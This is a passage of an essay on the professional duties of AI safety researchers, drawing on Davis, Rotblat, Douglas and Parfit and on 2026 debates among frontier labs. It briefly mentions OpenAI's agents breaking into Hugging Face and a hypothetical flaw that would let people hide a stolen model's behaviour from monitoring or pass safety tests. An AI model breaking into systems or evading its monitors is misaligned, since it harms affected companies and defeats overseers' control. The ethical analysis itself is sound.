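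This answer works better for wicked standards than for mistaken ones. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers at NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept damage to the O-rings as normal because one shuttle after another had returned safely. If she is right, their shared judgment about acceptable risk had gone wrong well before Lund changed his recommendation. The shared flaw case is similar, since researchers at three laboratories trust a method that doesn't work as well as they think. If professional loyalty meant only following accepted practice, it would discourage anyone from pointing out the flaw. Merton's organised scepticism is a useful addition to Davis's theory because it makes criticising the common method part of what colleagues owe one another.

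### Whether AI safety research is a profession

Davis argues in *Profession and Professionalism* that a profession depends on a common moral ideal or code, rather than on the features sociologists usually use to identify one, such as high income, status, advanced education and an important social function. AI safety researchers at frontier laboratories would easily qualify by the sociologists' criteria, and so would technical managers. Technical managers typically earn much more than nurses, but unlike nurses they don't have a profession, because they share no moral ideal or code.

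Davis defines a profession as a group of people in the same occupation who organise voluntarily to earn their living by openly pursuing a moral ideal. They must pursue it by permissible means and hold themselves to more than law, the market and ordinary morality require.

AI safety researchers come close to sharing an occupation. Most technical researchers use the same machine learning methods, read the same papers and could do one another's jobs after some retraining. But Davis applies this criterion strictly enough to put chemists and chemical engineers in separate occupations, because they train in different departments, learn different skills and generally do different work. Safety researchers come from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and some write policy without training models. The technical researchers probably meet the criterion, but the field as a whole doesn't.

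AI safety researchers have barely organised as a profession. They hold workshops and conferences, and staff of rival companies have signed joint letters, but no body represents the profession or decides what its members must do. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is made up of companies rather than individual researchers. Davis wouldn't require a formal body, because he thinks a profession's real organisation consists of the standards its members accept in practice, but safety researchers would still need such standards.

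Researchers who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm have a moral ideal, and any reasonable person can see the good in it. They disagree about whether working at a frontier laboratory serves this ideal, since their work may help the laboratory build dangerous systems sooner. Those who think it makes matters worse would also doubt that the means are permissible. But this disagreement doesn't prevent them from having a profession, since doctors also disagree about the best way to serve health.

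It is less clear that safety researchers pursue the ideal openly, which for Davis means declaring their profession. Some call themselves safety or alignment researchers, but OpenAI and Anthropic employ many researchers as "members of technical staff", a title that doesn't name a profession. Researchers who haven't claimed to belong to a profession can hardly have used its reputation to their advantage.

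The field mainly lacks shared standards that go beyond law and the market. In 2025, researchers from several rival laboratories jointly urged developers to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring, but a researcher whose employer ignores this recommendation doesn't lose her standing in the field. Laboratories have their own safety policies, but those bind her as an employee, and the company can rewrite them. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, notes that scholars who think the builders of AI systems owe special duties to the public hardly agree on what those duties are.

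AI safety research therefore isn't yet a profession by Davis's definition, although it meets some of the criteria. Many AI safety researchers may belong to another profession. Software engineers, for instance, have a code of ethics, though Byrne says that Davis doesn't count them as true engineers, partly because their code differs too much from the engineers' codes.

### A Hippocratic oath for AI developers

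Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, wants to turn AI engineering into a licensed profession with its own "Hippocratic" code. She argues that the market pushes companies to build quickly and cut corners, while neither customers nor regulators can tell good AI from bad. Because engineers have the power to shape the systems, she would give each engineer a duty to do no harm.

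The proposal became more topical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face. That October, in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, Gosier (2026) asked Sharma how it would work. An association of engineers would set standards, investigate complaints, discipline members and protect them. An engineer could then refuse an order because it broke her profession's safety standards, without having to resign. Sharma hopes a shared ethos would also give engineers a loyalty to something outside their employer.

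Legal liability would strengthen the engineer's position. In Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, Sharma argues that engineers who can be sued for malpractice have grounds for refusal that their employers must take seriously. An article in Lawfare adds that engineers would share information across companies to identify risks and design solutions together.

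The scheme fits Davis's theory well. A manager who can hire only licensed engineers, each of whom could lose her licence for taking the same shortcut, gains little by dismissing the one who refuses. Reciting an oath would do much less. Davis doesn't think promises are what bind professionals, and an oath that most engineers ignored would also have no force. Suskind (2025), a surgeon, makes a similar appeal in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, having just watched her son recite medicine's promise to do no harm. New doctors who make that promise join a profession that already has ways of training and disciplining its members, while AI engineers would still have to build them.

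The standards would be hard to write. "Do no harm" doesn't settle whether to delay a model that would help some people and endanger others, and Lawfare concedes that the oath is an ideal and can't guarantee outcomes. Malpractice law would not supply standards quickly, because courts often judge a professional by what competent colleagues would have done, and in a field with few settled practices nobody may know what that is. Engineers who fear lawsuits might also avoid writing down what they find, which would be particularly bad for safety research.

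Licensing could also protect licence holders by raising their pay and shutting out critics who learned the subject elsewhere. Sharma devotes part of her article to preventing such protectionism. Employers might also avoid the scheme, since AI companies would surely ask for an industrial exemption of their own.

Most importantly for engineers whose states compete, an American licence would cover laboratories A and B but not C. Sharma told Gosier that she doesn't expect the United States to slow down AI development unless its competitors agree to slow down too. Legislators who feared falling behind might also resist strict licensing. Sharma accepts that the proposal is "not a quick fix". In her view, professions develop when practitioners can meet freely and share what they know, which could in principle happen across borders before any government issues a licence.

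### The flaw and the colleagues at laboratory C

If the researcher at A owes her duty to her profession, she should treat the flaw as a concern for the whole field. She should report it within A and ask to share it with people elsewhere who rely on the method. She can leave out the details of A's models, which they don't need. She could also propose the arrangement that computer security researchers often use, in which they warn the makers of faulty software privately and publish after the makers have had time to repair it.

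If her managers refuse, she is in a position like Lund's. To justify keeping quiet for A's benefit, she would have to accept that any safety researcher may hide a flaw in a common method whenever it benefits their employer. She has good reason to reject that, since A also depends on people elsewhere to report what they find. So she can object as a safety researcher, and the other safety researchers at A should support her.

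Whether she may go further and break her contract depends partly on whether researchers elsewhere share such findings. If they do, keeping quiet would be a kind of cheating, which is a strong reason to weigh against her promise to A. If they don't, she wouldn't be cheating by keeping quiet, so the argument from fair play is weakest where secrecy is worst. She could still appeal to the software engineers' code or to the ordinary duty to warn people in danger. She might also try to start a practice of sharing, which would be easier if the laboratories expected to deal with one another repeatedly.

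On Merton's account, safety researchers at C belong to the group if they contribute findings and submit them to criticism. If professional duties come from a bargain with society, they probably don't belong, because their bargain is with another society. Davis's theory leaves the question open, since he holds that one occupation can contain several professions with different standards, as medicine does with physicians and osteopaths. Researchers at C may do the same work as the researcher at A but put the state first, as the Chinese engineers' creed of 1941 required, or their government may forbid them to disclose flaws. If they could never share findings in return, the researcher at A wouldn't owe them the finding under fair play, though she might still owe them a warning as people in danger.

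She would need evidence of how they behave, because their nationality isn't enough. A researcher at C who publishes the failures of her own laboratory's methods has a better claim to the finding than a researcher at B who uses everyone else's results and shares none.

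## The case for humanity

The fourth view is that the researcher owes a duty to protect C's users to the users themselves, and owes the same duty to anyone else the danger could reach, whoever employs her and whatever their citizenship. This differs from Davis's theory, on which she owes it to her fellow researchers to protect the users. Physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons did much to publicize the fourth view, and one of them, Joseph Rotblat, also tried to turn it into a rule for young scientists.

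### Why Rotblat joined the bomb project and left it

In February 1939 Rotblat was working in Poland, where his experiments showed that a splitting uranium atom releases spare neutrons. He calculated that these could split other atoms fast enough to cause a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind, because he thought scientists had no business working on weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. By then in England, he argued with himself all summer, until Germany overran Poland. By the end of the year he was in Liverpool, doing experiments for a bomb.

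Joseph Rotblat told himself that the Allies needed the bomb only to threaten retaliation if Hitler used one. He later called this reasoning folly. He wrote that Hitler's last order from his bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany (reprinted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*).

Early in 1944 Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. He saw how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb and began to doubt that Germany could build one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a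 nuclear arms race between East and West. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

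Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany, and he asked them why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

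The story may be less simple than this. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, his first public account, warned that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and a quarrel with the Americans over French scientists had given the head of the British team a reason to send non-British members home. Brown adds that for some years afterwards Rotblat continued to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. In a comment on the article, Stan Norris notes that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more to him than the remark did.

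Even by his own account, Rotblat was loyal to a side. He began the work to protect people from Hitler, and Groves's remark upset him partly because it was unfair to an ally. But he thought his side needed a justification for asking him to make such a weapon, and he stopped when he no longer believed in that justification.

### The manifesto and the oath

In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of the danger of nuclear war in his BBC radio broadcast "Man's Peril". He thought the next step was an authoritative statement by scientists, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Russell and Einstein (1955) published that statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, with nine other signatories, including Rotblat and the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The signatories said they were speaking as "members of the species Man, whose continued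 existence is in doubt".

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a hydrogen bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and that its fallout could drift far beyond its target. The best authorities thought that a war with many such bombs might kill everyone. If so, a scientist could no longer protect her own side by helping it to win, and she had to ask how to prevent the war. The signatories didn't think a ban on the weapons would be enough, because both sides would start making them again once fighting broke out, so they urged governments to give up war itself.

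It is unusually easy to argue for a duty to humanity in this case, because everyone faces the same disaster and a clear-headed patriot should reach the same conclusion. We can learn less from it about dangers that one side can escape by leaving the other to face them.

The manifesto also gave individual scientists little to do beyond meeting to discuss the danger, and those meetings began two years later with the Pugwash conferences. Rotblat (1995) asked for much more in *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*. He quoted an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, for scientists in all countries to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. He said scientists had a duty to expose research whose purpose a government or company was hiding, even though they might suffer severely for it. He gave the example of Mordechai Vanunu, the technician then in prison for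 revealing Israel's nuclear weapons programme. He also proposed a voluntary Hippocratic oath for people starting scientific careers.

In a 1999 essay for Physics World, Rotblat compared scientists to doctors. Doctors take an oath because their patients' lives depend on them, and he thought scientists had acquired a somewhat similar role towards humanity. The biologist Lewis Wolpert quotes the pledge that Rotblat favoured, which came from the American student branch of Pugwash. Those who take it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act.

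The promise about harm covers only intended harm. An engineer who carelessly releases a dangerous system doesn't intend to hurt anyone, and Rotblat began work on the bomb to prevent harm. The promise to think first covers some of these cases, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

### Equal worth and harms that cross borders

The main philosophical support for the view is cosmopolitanism. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005) describes cosmopolitanism as the idea that individuals are the ultimate units of moral worth and deserve equal consideration whatever their nationality. Nielsen (2005) concludes that people should subordinate any patriotic concern to the ideal of a worldwide community of equals.

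Professionals can owe more to some people than to others even if everyone has equal worth. A nurse can believe that all the patients in a hospital matter equally and still owe more to those on her own ward. But it is hard for someone who accepts equal worth to justify exposing strangers to dangers they would protect their neighbours from. If it would be wrong for laboratory A to release a badly monitored model in its home city, it would be just as wrong to release that model only abroad.

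A technology can harm people who have had no dealings with its makers. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Pacific, showered fallout on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. The crew of 23 fell ill, and one died that September. They had no vote in the United States, no contract with its laboratories and no part in any bargain between American scientists and American society. Arguments that start from a promise, a debt or fair play therefore can't explain why anyone owed these men protection. The same is true of people who haven't been born yet. If scientists owe either group anything, the duty can't depend on past dealings.

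### The ordinary duty to take care

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Douglas (2003), a philosopher of science, finds such a duty in everyday morality. She distinguishes the responsibilities that come with a role from the general ones everybody has, which include a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but should have known better. Someone who burns the brush off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent. If he sees that the fire may spread and doesn't care, he is reckless. Either way, he is to blame if it burns his neighbour's land.

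A role can sometimes reduce a general duty. Defence lawyers, such as Robert Garrow's, may keep a client's past crimes secret, but Douglas thinks this is acceptable only because the legal system gives someone else the job of uncovering crime. Scientists have sometimes claimed a similar exemption. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that understanding nature is so hard that those who attempt it "can dare to accept no handicaps". He later signed the manifesto, which didn't strictly contradict his argument because it mainly asked governments for restraint.

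Douglas gives two reasons for refusing the exemption. One is that the value of knowledge doesn't justify every way of getting it. We don't allow testing chemicals on children, for example, though it would teach us a lot. The other is that nobody outside the work could take over thinking about its risks. Many of the choices that matter come up in the middle of a project, when a scientist adjusts a method or interprets unclear data, and readers of the final report may never learn of them. Outsiders would hardly have known to ask, for instance, whether the first test of the atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Scientists considered this before the test, and Bethe worked out that it couldn't happen.

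Society could relieve scientists of this burden only by having overseers who followed every project at each stage and could change its course. Scientists would then lose most of their freedom to direct their own work. Douglas concludes that they have to choose between keeping the responsibility and giving up their autonomy. They can get help, as they do from the boards that review experiments on people. But they can never hand over all of the responsibility, according to a summary of one of her later lectures (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2017).

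An engineer at A might reply that her laboratory has a safety team to think about risk for her. That could reasonably reduce her share of the responsibility, but it doesn't excuse the researcher in the shared flaw case, who is on the safety team and knows something the others don't.

Douglas's argument doesn't mention borders, so it requires A's staff to take care that A's models don't endanger anyone, at home or abroad. It may not require the researcher to warn other laboratories, because recklessness concerns the risks people create themselves, and B and C create the risks from their own models. As with who counts as her public, the answer depends largely on whether A promoted the method. If A merely noticed the fault, Douglas's duty of care isn't enough to require a warning, and the researcher would need a further duty to warn people in danger. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*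 (Douglas 2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities also expect them to benefit humanity. That would cover a warning, but it is much vaguer than a duty to take care, because nobody can benefit humanity in every possible way.

### A strong version and a weak version

The claim that scientists serve humanity has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a scientist owes professional duties only to humanity, and her contract and citizenship matter only when they affect how her actions turn out for people. On the weak version, she also owes duties to her employer, country and colleagues, but her duties to humanity limit what any of them may ask of her.

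Suppose A has a secret technique for running models cheaply, and a foreign hospital network could use it to save money. Nobody is in danger. On the strong version, the researcher should at least consider leaking the technique. On the weak version, she still owes A her silence, even if a leak would do slightly more good.

Russell and Einstein wanted people to set their loyalties aside while deciding whether to risk a war that might kill everyone. They didn't expect neutrality in general, and they say that most of the signatories were not neutral between East and West. This is a much smaller demand than the strong version, even though their closing words, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", sound like it. Rotblat clearly chose the weak version in 1995. He called for a new loyalty to mankind, in addition to loyalties to family and nation, because the whole human race now needed protection.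 He said he wasn't asking anyone to give up national loyalties. Most cosmopolitans would probably agree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only a few versions of cosmopolitanism serve mainly to deny special obligations to local political bodies.

The weak version is harder to specify because it has to define the limits. Weapons that could end civilisation are plainly beyond those limits, but most dangers that engineers discover are much smaller. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, observes that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their responsibilities, and proposes reconciling them at the group level. A laboratory could apply this idea by agreeing with its staff in advance which dangers they may report outside the laboratory. However, such an agreement wouldn't settle much if the laboratory set the threshold to suit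 itself.

### Whether humanity can be owed anything

Humanity as a whole has no way to release a scientist from a duty, tell her what it wants, or complain. The closest it has come to giving instructions may be the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in 1946, which Rotblat cites because it was adopted unanimously and called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. But the Assembly then consisted of 51 governments, some of which ruled colonies whose people had no say. A scientist who wants to serve humanity usually has to work out for herself what it needs, and she can get this badly wrong.

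Rotblat's comparison with medicine is imperfect because a conscious patient can refuse treatment. Humanity is more like a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious. Doctors may do what such a patient urgently and obviously needs, but they shouldn't make other improvements. If this second comparison is apt, it supports a duty to protect people from grave dangers more strongly than it supports a general licence to act on their behalf.

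Defenders can again reply that scientists owe the duty to each endangered person separately. Russell and Einstein came close to this view when they complained that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract". They thought people didn't grasp that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. The Japanese fishermen and their families could complain, and in 1955 the United States paid Japan two million dollars in compensation without accepting legal liability.

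This reply is hard to defend if each person can veto any risk to himself. Every flight slightly endangers the people under its path, and no airline could get permission from all of them. Feinberg's definitions help because under them only unreasonable risks are wrong. Someone living under a flight path has a claim to careful maintenance and trained pilots, and an airline that provides both doesn't wrong him by flying overhead.

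People can owe duties to others they cannot name. A dairy that sells contaminated milk wrongs whoever drinks it, and a company that buries leaking waste in 2026 may wrong a child born in 2040. But large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person living in 2150 may exist only because of a reckless choice made now. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made her worse off. Some philosophers answer that she could still complain if the choice violated one of her rights, such as a right not to be poisoned.

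Extinction raises a different problem, because no later generations would exist to be wronged by it. The people alive at the time would be wronged if somebody's recklessness killed them. Any further duty to ensure that humanity has a future seems to be owed to nobody in particular, like the duty to give to charity, though it could still be very serious.

### Room for special ties

A duty to everyone could leave no room for anything else. Parents who pay for their daughter's piano lessons could have bought vaccines for strangers, and an engineer who spends the week on her employer's billing system could have worked on malaria. Held and Maffettone (2017) accept in *Cosmopolitanism* that cosmopolitans should explain how special ties fit into their moral outlook.

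Defenders of the strong version can explain many of these ties by how they benefit everyone. Children do better when each has a few adults who know them well than they would if all adults looked after all children equally. Likewise, engineers at each laboratory know their own systems best, so it makes sense for them to look after their own users.

On this account, a local duty extends only as far as it serves people in general. If a child's parents die, other adults have to care for the child. If C's engineers can't protect their users because they don't know about the flaw, some of the responsibility passes to people who do know. Applbaum asks how such partial efforts add up, which is especially hard to answer when the efforts are split between rival laboratories in rival states.

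Critics object that this explanation gives people the wrong reason for caring about one another, as when a man sits with his dying father because the custom benefits mankind. The objection is much weaker against professional ties, since A's managers would probably not be hurt to learn that their engineers keep trade secrets only because trade secrets are useful. The strong version is therefore more believable as an account of professional duties than of a whole life. It still does not explain promises well, because A relied on the researcher's word and not on her estimate of what would be best for the world. On the weak version, promises and friendships count in their own right, and the duty to humanity only stops people from using them to justify putting others in serious danger.

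### What the researcher should do on each version

On both versions, C's users matter as much as B's. But a description of the flaw also shows people how to evade the monitoring. Thieves could use it to hide what they were making a stolen model do, and a careless laboratory could use it to pass safety tests it should fail. Because telling people is the researcher's own act, Douglas's duty of care applies to it directly. The researcher would be reckless to publish the flaw knowing that attackers would probably use it before anyone could repair the monitoring.

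On the strong version, she should choose whichever course leaves people safest. Like computer security researchers, she should probably warn B and C privately before publishing anything. She should include a repair if she has one. Otherwise, she could tell them to stop relying on the method without explaining exactly what it misses, and they could restrict their models in the meantime. If she had good evidence that someone at C would pass the details to attackers, she should withhold them from C, and the same goes for B. If A forbade any warning, she should break her contract when she expected that to prevent more harm than it caused, including the damage to trust between laboratories and their safety researchers, though this is difficult for one person to estimate.

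On the weak version, she should first report the flaw and let A handle the warning, as a loyal employee would. But A can't ask her to help hide a serious danger to protect its lead. If a manager told her to assure an outside evaluator that the monitoring worked, she would have to refuse. Her government could ask her to send any warning through its own officials, but it couldn't ask her to leave people at C in serious danger merely to keep C behind.

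If A did nothing, the weak version would free her from her promise of silence but would not automatically require her to speak. Whether she had to speak would depend on how grave the danger was, whether anyone else was likely to give a warning, and how easily someone could misuse the warning. If the method missed only trivial behaviour, such as a model occasionally padding its answers, she should keep A's secret. Under the strong version, she should tell B and C even about that, provided the warning did more good than harm.

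## What happens when each professional serves their own side

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that when everyone puts their own side first, all the people they are trying to help can end up worse off, even if everyone succeeds. This could happen when researchers each put their own employer or country first.

### Parfit's argument

In one of Parfit's examples, two parents can't communicate, and each has a child who is about to suffer a broken finger and a broken leg. Each parent has time either to save their own child's finger or to save the other child's leg. If both save their own child's finger, both children break a leg, whereas if each had helped the other's child, both children would have broken only a finger. Yet neither parent has miscalculated, because saving their own child's finger spares that child one injury whatever the other parent does.

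Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people would achieve the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. This can happen when a theory gives people different aims, such as the good of their own child, employer or country. He thought it could not happen to a theory that gives everyone the same aim, such as the good of all children.

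Egoism has the same problem, but Parfit thought this did it less damage because egoism is a theory about what it is rational for one person to do and is not meant to produce good results for a group. A morality is meant for everyone to follow together, so it fails by its own standard if people do badly because they all follow it. Parfit proposed that people in this position should do what would be best for everyone's children if they all did it, at least when enough others do the same.

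A defender of special duties can rightly reply that loyal people who see the problem will try to make an agreement, because it would benefit their own side. But they may have no way to make one, and each of them will still have a reason to break it whenever nobody would notice.

### The choice to share a finding

Suppose two laboratories each have a safety finding that the other lacks. If a laboratory shares its finding, its own side loses 1 and the other side gains 3. The table shows each side's net result, own side first.

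| | Other side shares | Other side withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Own side shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Own side withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A researcher who owes her duty to her employer should withhold. If the other laboratory shares, her side gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If the other laboratory withholds, her side gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by sharing. Her counterpart can reason the same way, so each side gets 0 when each could have had 2 by sharing.

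If she owes her duty to her nation, the answer depends on where the other laboratory is. Sharing with laboratory B, in her own country, takes 1 from one group of her fellow citizens and gives 3 to another, so she should share regardless of what B does. Sharing with laboratory C, in the rival state, takes 1 from her country, so she is in the same position as someone who owes her duty to her employer.

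Under the profession's rule of fair play, she owes C's researchers the finding if they share theirs, and may keep it if they don't. Two researchers who follow this rule could both share or both withhold, depending on what each expects of the other. To get the better result, where both share, each needs some assurance about what the other will do, but neither has to become less loyal.

If she owes her duty to humanity, she should share even if the other side doesn't, because each shared finding adds 2 to the total. Under the weak version of that view, A may still ask her to withhold the finding unless the 3 represents protecting people from serious danger.

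Two researchers who care equally about everyone therefore get 2 for each side, while two loyal ones get nothing for theirs, which is Parfit's point. But if only one is loyal, the loyal researcher's side gains 3 and the other side loses 1. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' choice of speed in the same terms. They may all be safer if they slow down together, but any laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat.

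### Repeated dealings

The laboratories will probably make this choice more than once. Suppose they keep sharing until one of them withholds, after which neither ever shares again. Let *w* be how much each round counts compared with the one before it. A laboratory that always shares gets 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *w*). A laboratory that withholds now gets 3 and then nothing. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − *w*) is at least 3, which is true when *w* is at least one third. If each round counts half as much as the one before it, sharing is worth 4 and withholding is worth 3.

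A minimum *w* of one third is low for two companies that expect to compete for decades. But *w* depends on the chance that there will be a next round as well as on patience. A laboratory that expects somebody to win the race for good next year may give the future very little weight, and cooperation can collapse even if its managers are patient.

The calculation also assumes that each side notices a breach at once. A withheld finding is hard to notice, because B may never learn that A had anything to share. If a breach has an even chance of being noticed in each round, *w* has to be at least one half, and if the chance is one in ten, *w* has to be at least about five sixths.

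### The claim that the safer side must lead

The strongest reply to the case for sharing appeals to everyone's interests rather than to loyalty. The argument is that one side is more careful than its rivals and must stay ahead, because whoever builds the most powerful AI first will largely determine how things turn out.

Suppose sharing the finding lowers the careful side's chance of leading by 0.3, and everyone together would gain 10 if that side led instead of its rival. The expected loss is then 3, more than the total gain of 2 from sharing. A researcher who cares equally about everyone should therefore withhold the finding, as a selfish one would. The loss of 1 in the table must exclude the lost lead, which would otherwise be counted twice.

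The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. If sharing lowered the chance of leading by only 0.1, the expected loss would be 1 and she should share. A drop of 0.3 seems large for disclosing a flaw in a monitoring method rather than a secret way of training better models. The warning might even slow C down while its engineers made repairs.

Sharing a safety finding also makes it less dangerous for the rival to lead. Suppose that A has a 0.6 chance of leading and that the loss if C leads is 10. The expected loss is then 0.4 times 10, or 4. If A shares the finding, its chance of leading falls to 0.3, but C becomes safer, and the loss if C leads falls to 5. The expected loss is now 0.7 times 5, or 3.5, so sharing is better even before counting its other benefits. Few single findings would make C that much safer, but treating the loss as fixed at 10 assumes that the finding doesn't make C's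 lead any safer.

If researchers at C make the original calculation with C as the careful side, both laboratories withhold and together give up a gain of 4. At least one of them is wrong about who is safer. Withholding doesn't protect either side's lead, because if both had shared, and the effects were equal, each would have lost 0.3 by giving and gained 0.3 by receiving. The claim that the safer side must lead is therefore a much better argument against giving findings away than against exchanging them.

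These two researchers share the aim of making everyone safe, so Parfit's direct objection doesn't apply to them. But he also called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they try to achieve them. Trying to help humanity can be self-defeating in this way if each side overrates itself.

The people who estimate the 0.3 and the 10 usually work for the side whose lead they are valuing. They know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly by reputation. They may also lose money, status and self-respect if their estimates count against that lead.

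### A letter from a former Anthropic employee

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes how he thinks this happened at Anthropic. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that it hires altruistic people. In his view this is part of the problem, because people who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, the company at first doubted whether it should work on making models more capable. It then aimed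 to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as desirable. He adds that it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

The former Anthropic researcher also thinks this reasoning affects how people at the company see their rivals. In his view, Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of other companies, so it has a motive to keep distrusting them, particularly OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees have a personal motive too, because they would feel worse about their own work if they thought better of competitors. He called his earlier attitude to Altman "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

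This is one former employee's account. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its safety research and recent sacrifices. His claim that the company has sped up the race overall depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can check. He says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, but someone who has left a company also has a motive to think he was right to go. The letter is more persuasive about the incentive than about the company's net effect. The incentive can influence honest people, and it would do so in the same way at OpenAI or at a laboratory in China.

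### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives a different account of its strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic is supposed to show that careful practices are possible and let the market for talent and customers spread them. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest.

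On this account, Anthropic would publish the researcher's finding, because Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods once they can read about them. But he admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and leading also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he holds a version of the claim that the safer side must lead, at least against foreign governments.

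In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example makes its rivals race too, which is a poor trade if the example isn't good enough. A company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote. There is some evidence that setting an example works. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise in September to admit embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access to check safety practices. thezvi adds that neither company has yet given them everything the promise implied.

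### Proposals on pace

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By late July, according to Axios, OpenAI had helped word a petition in which employees of several laboratories asked the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Both companies made further proposals in the autumn. They face the same problem as the one in the table, except that they are choosing whether to delay rather than whether to share. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a company that delayed alone, even briefly, could lose much of its lead.

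In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought some forms of coordination between companies raised legal difficulties and would need government support. Altman replied that laboratories could start reassuring the public without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

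On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed figures that laboratories normally keep secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the present method of reading models' written reasoning.

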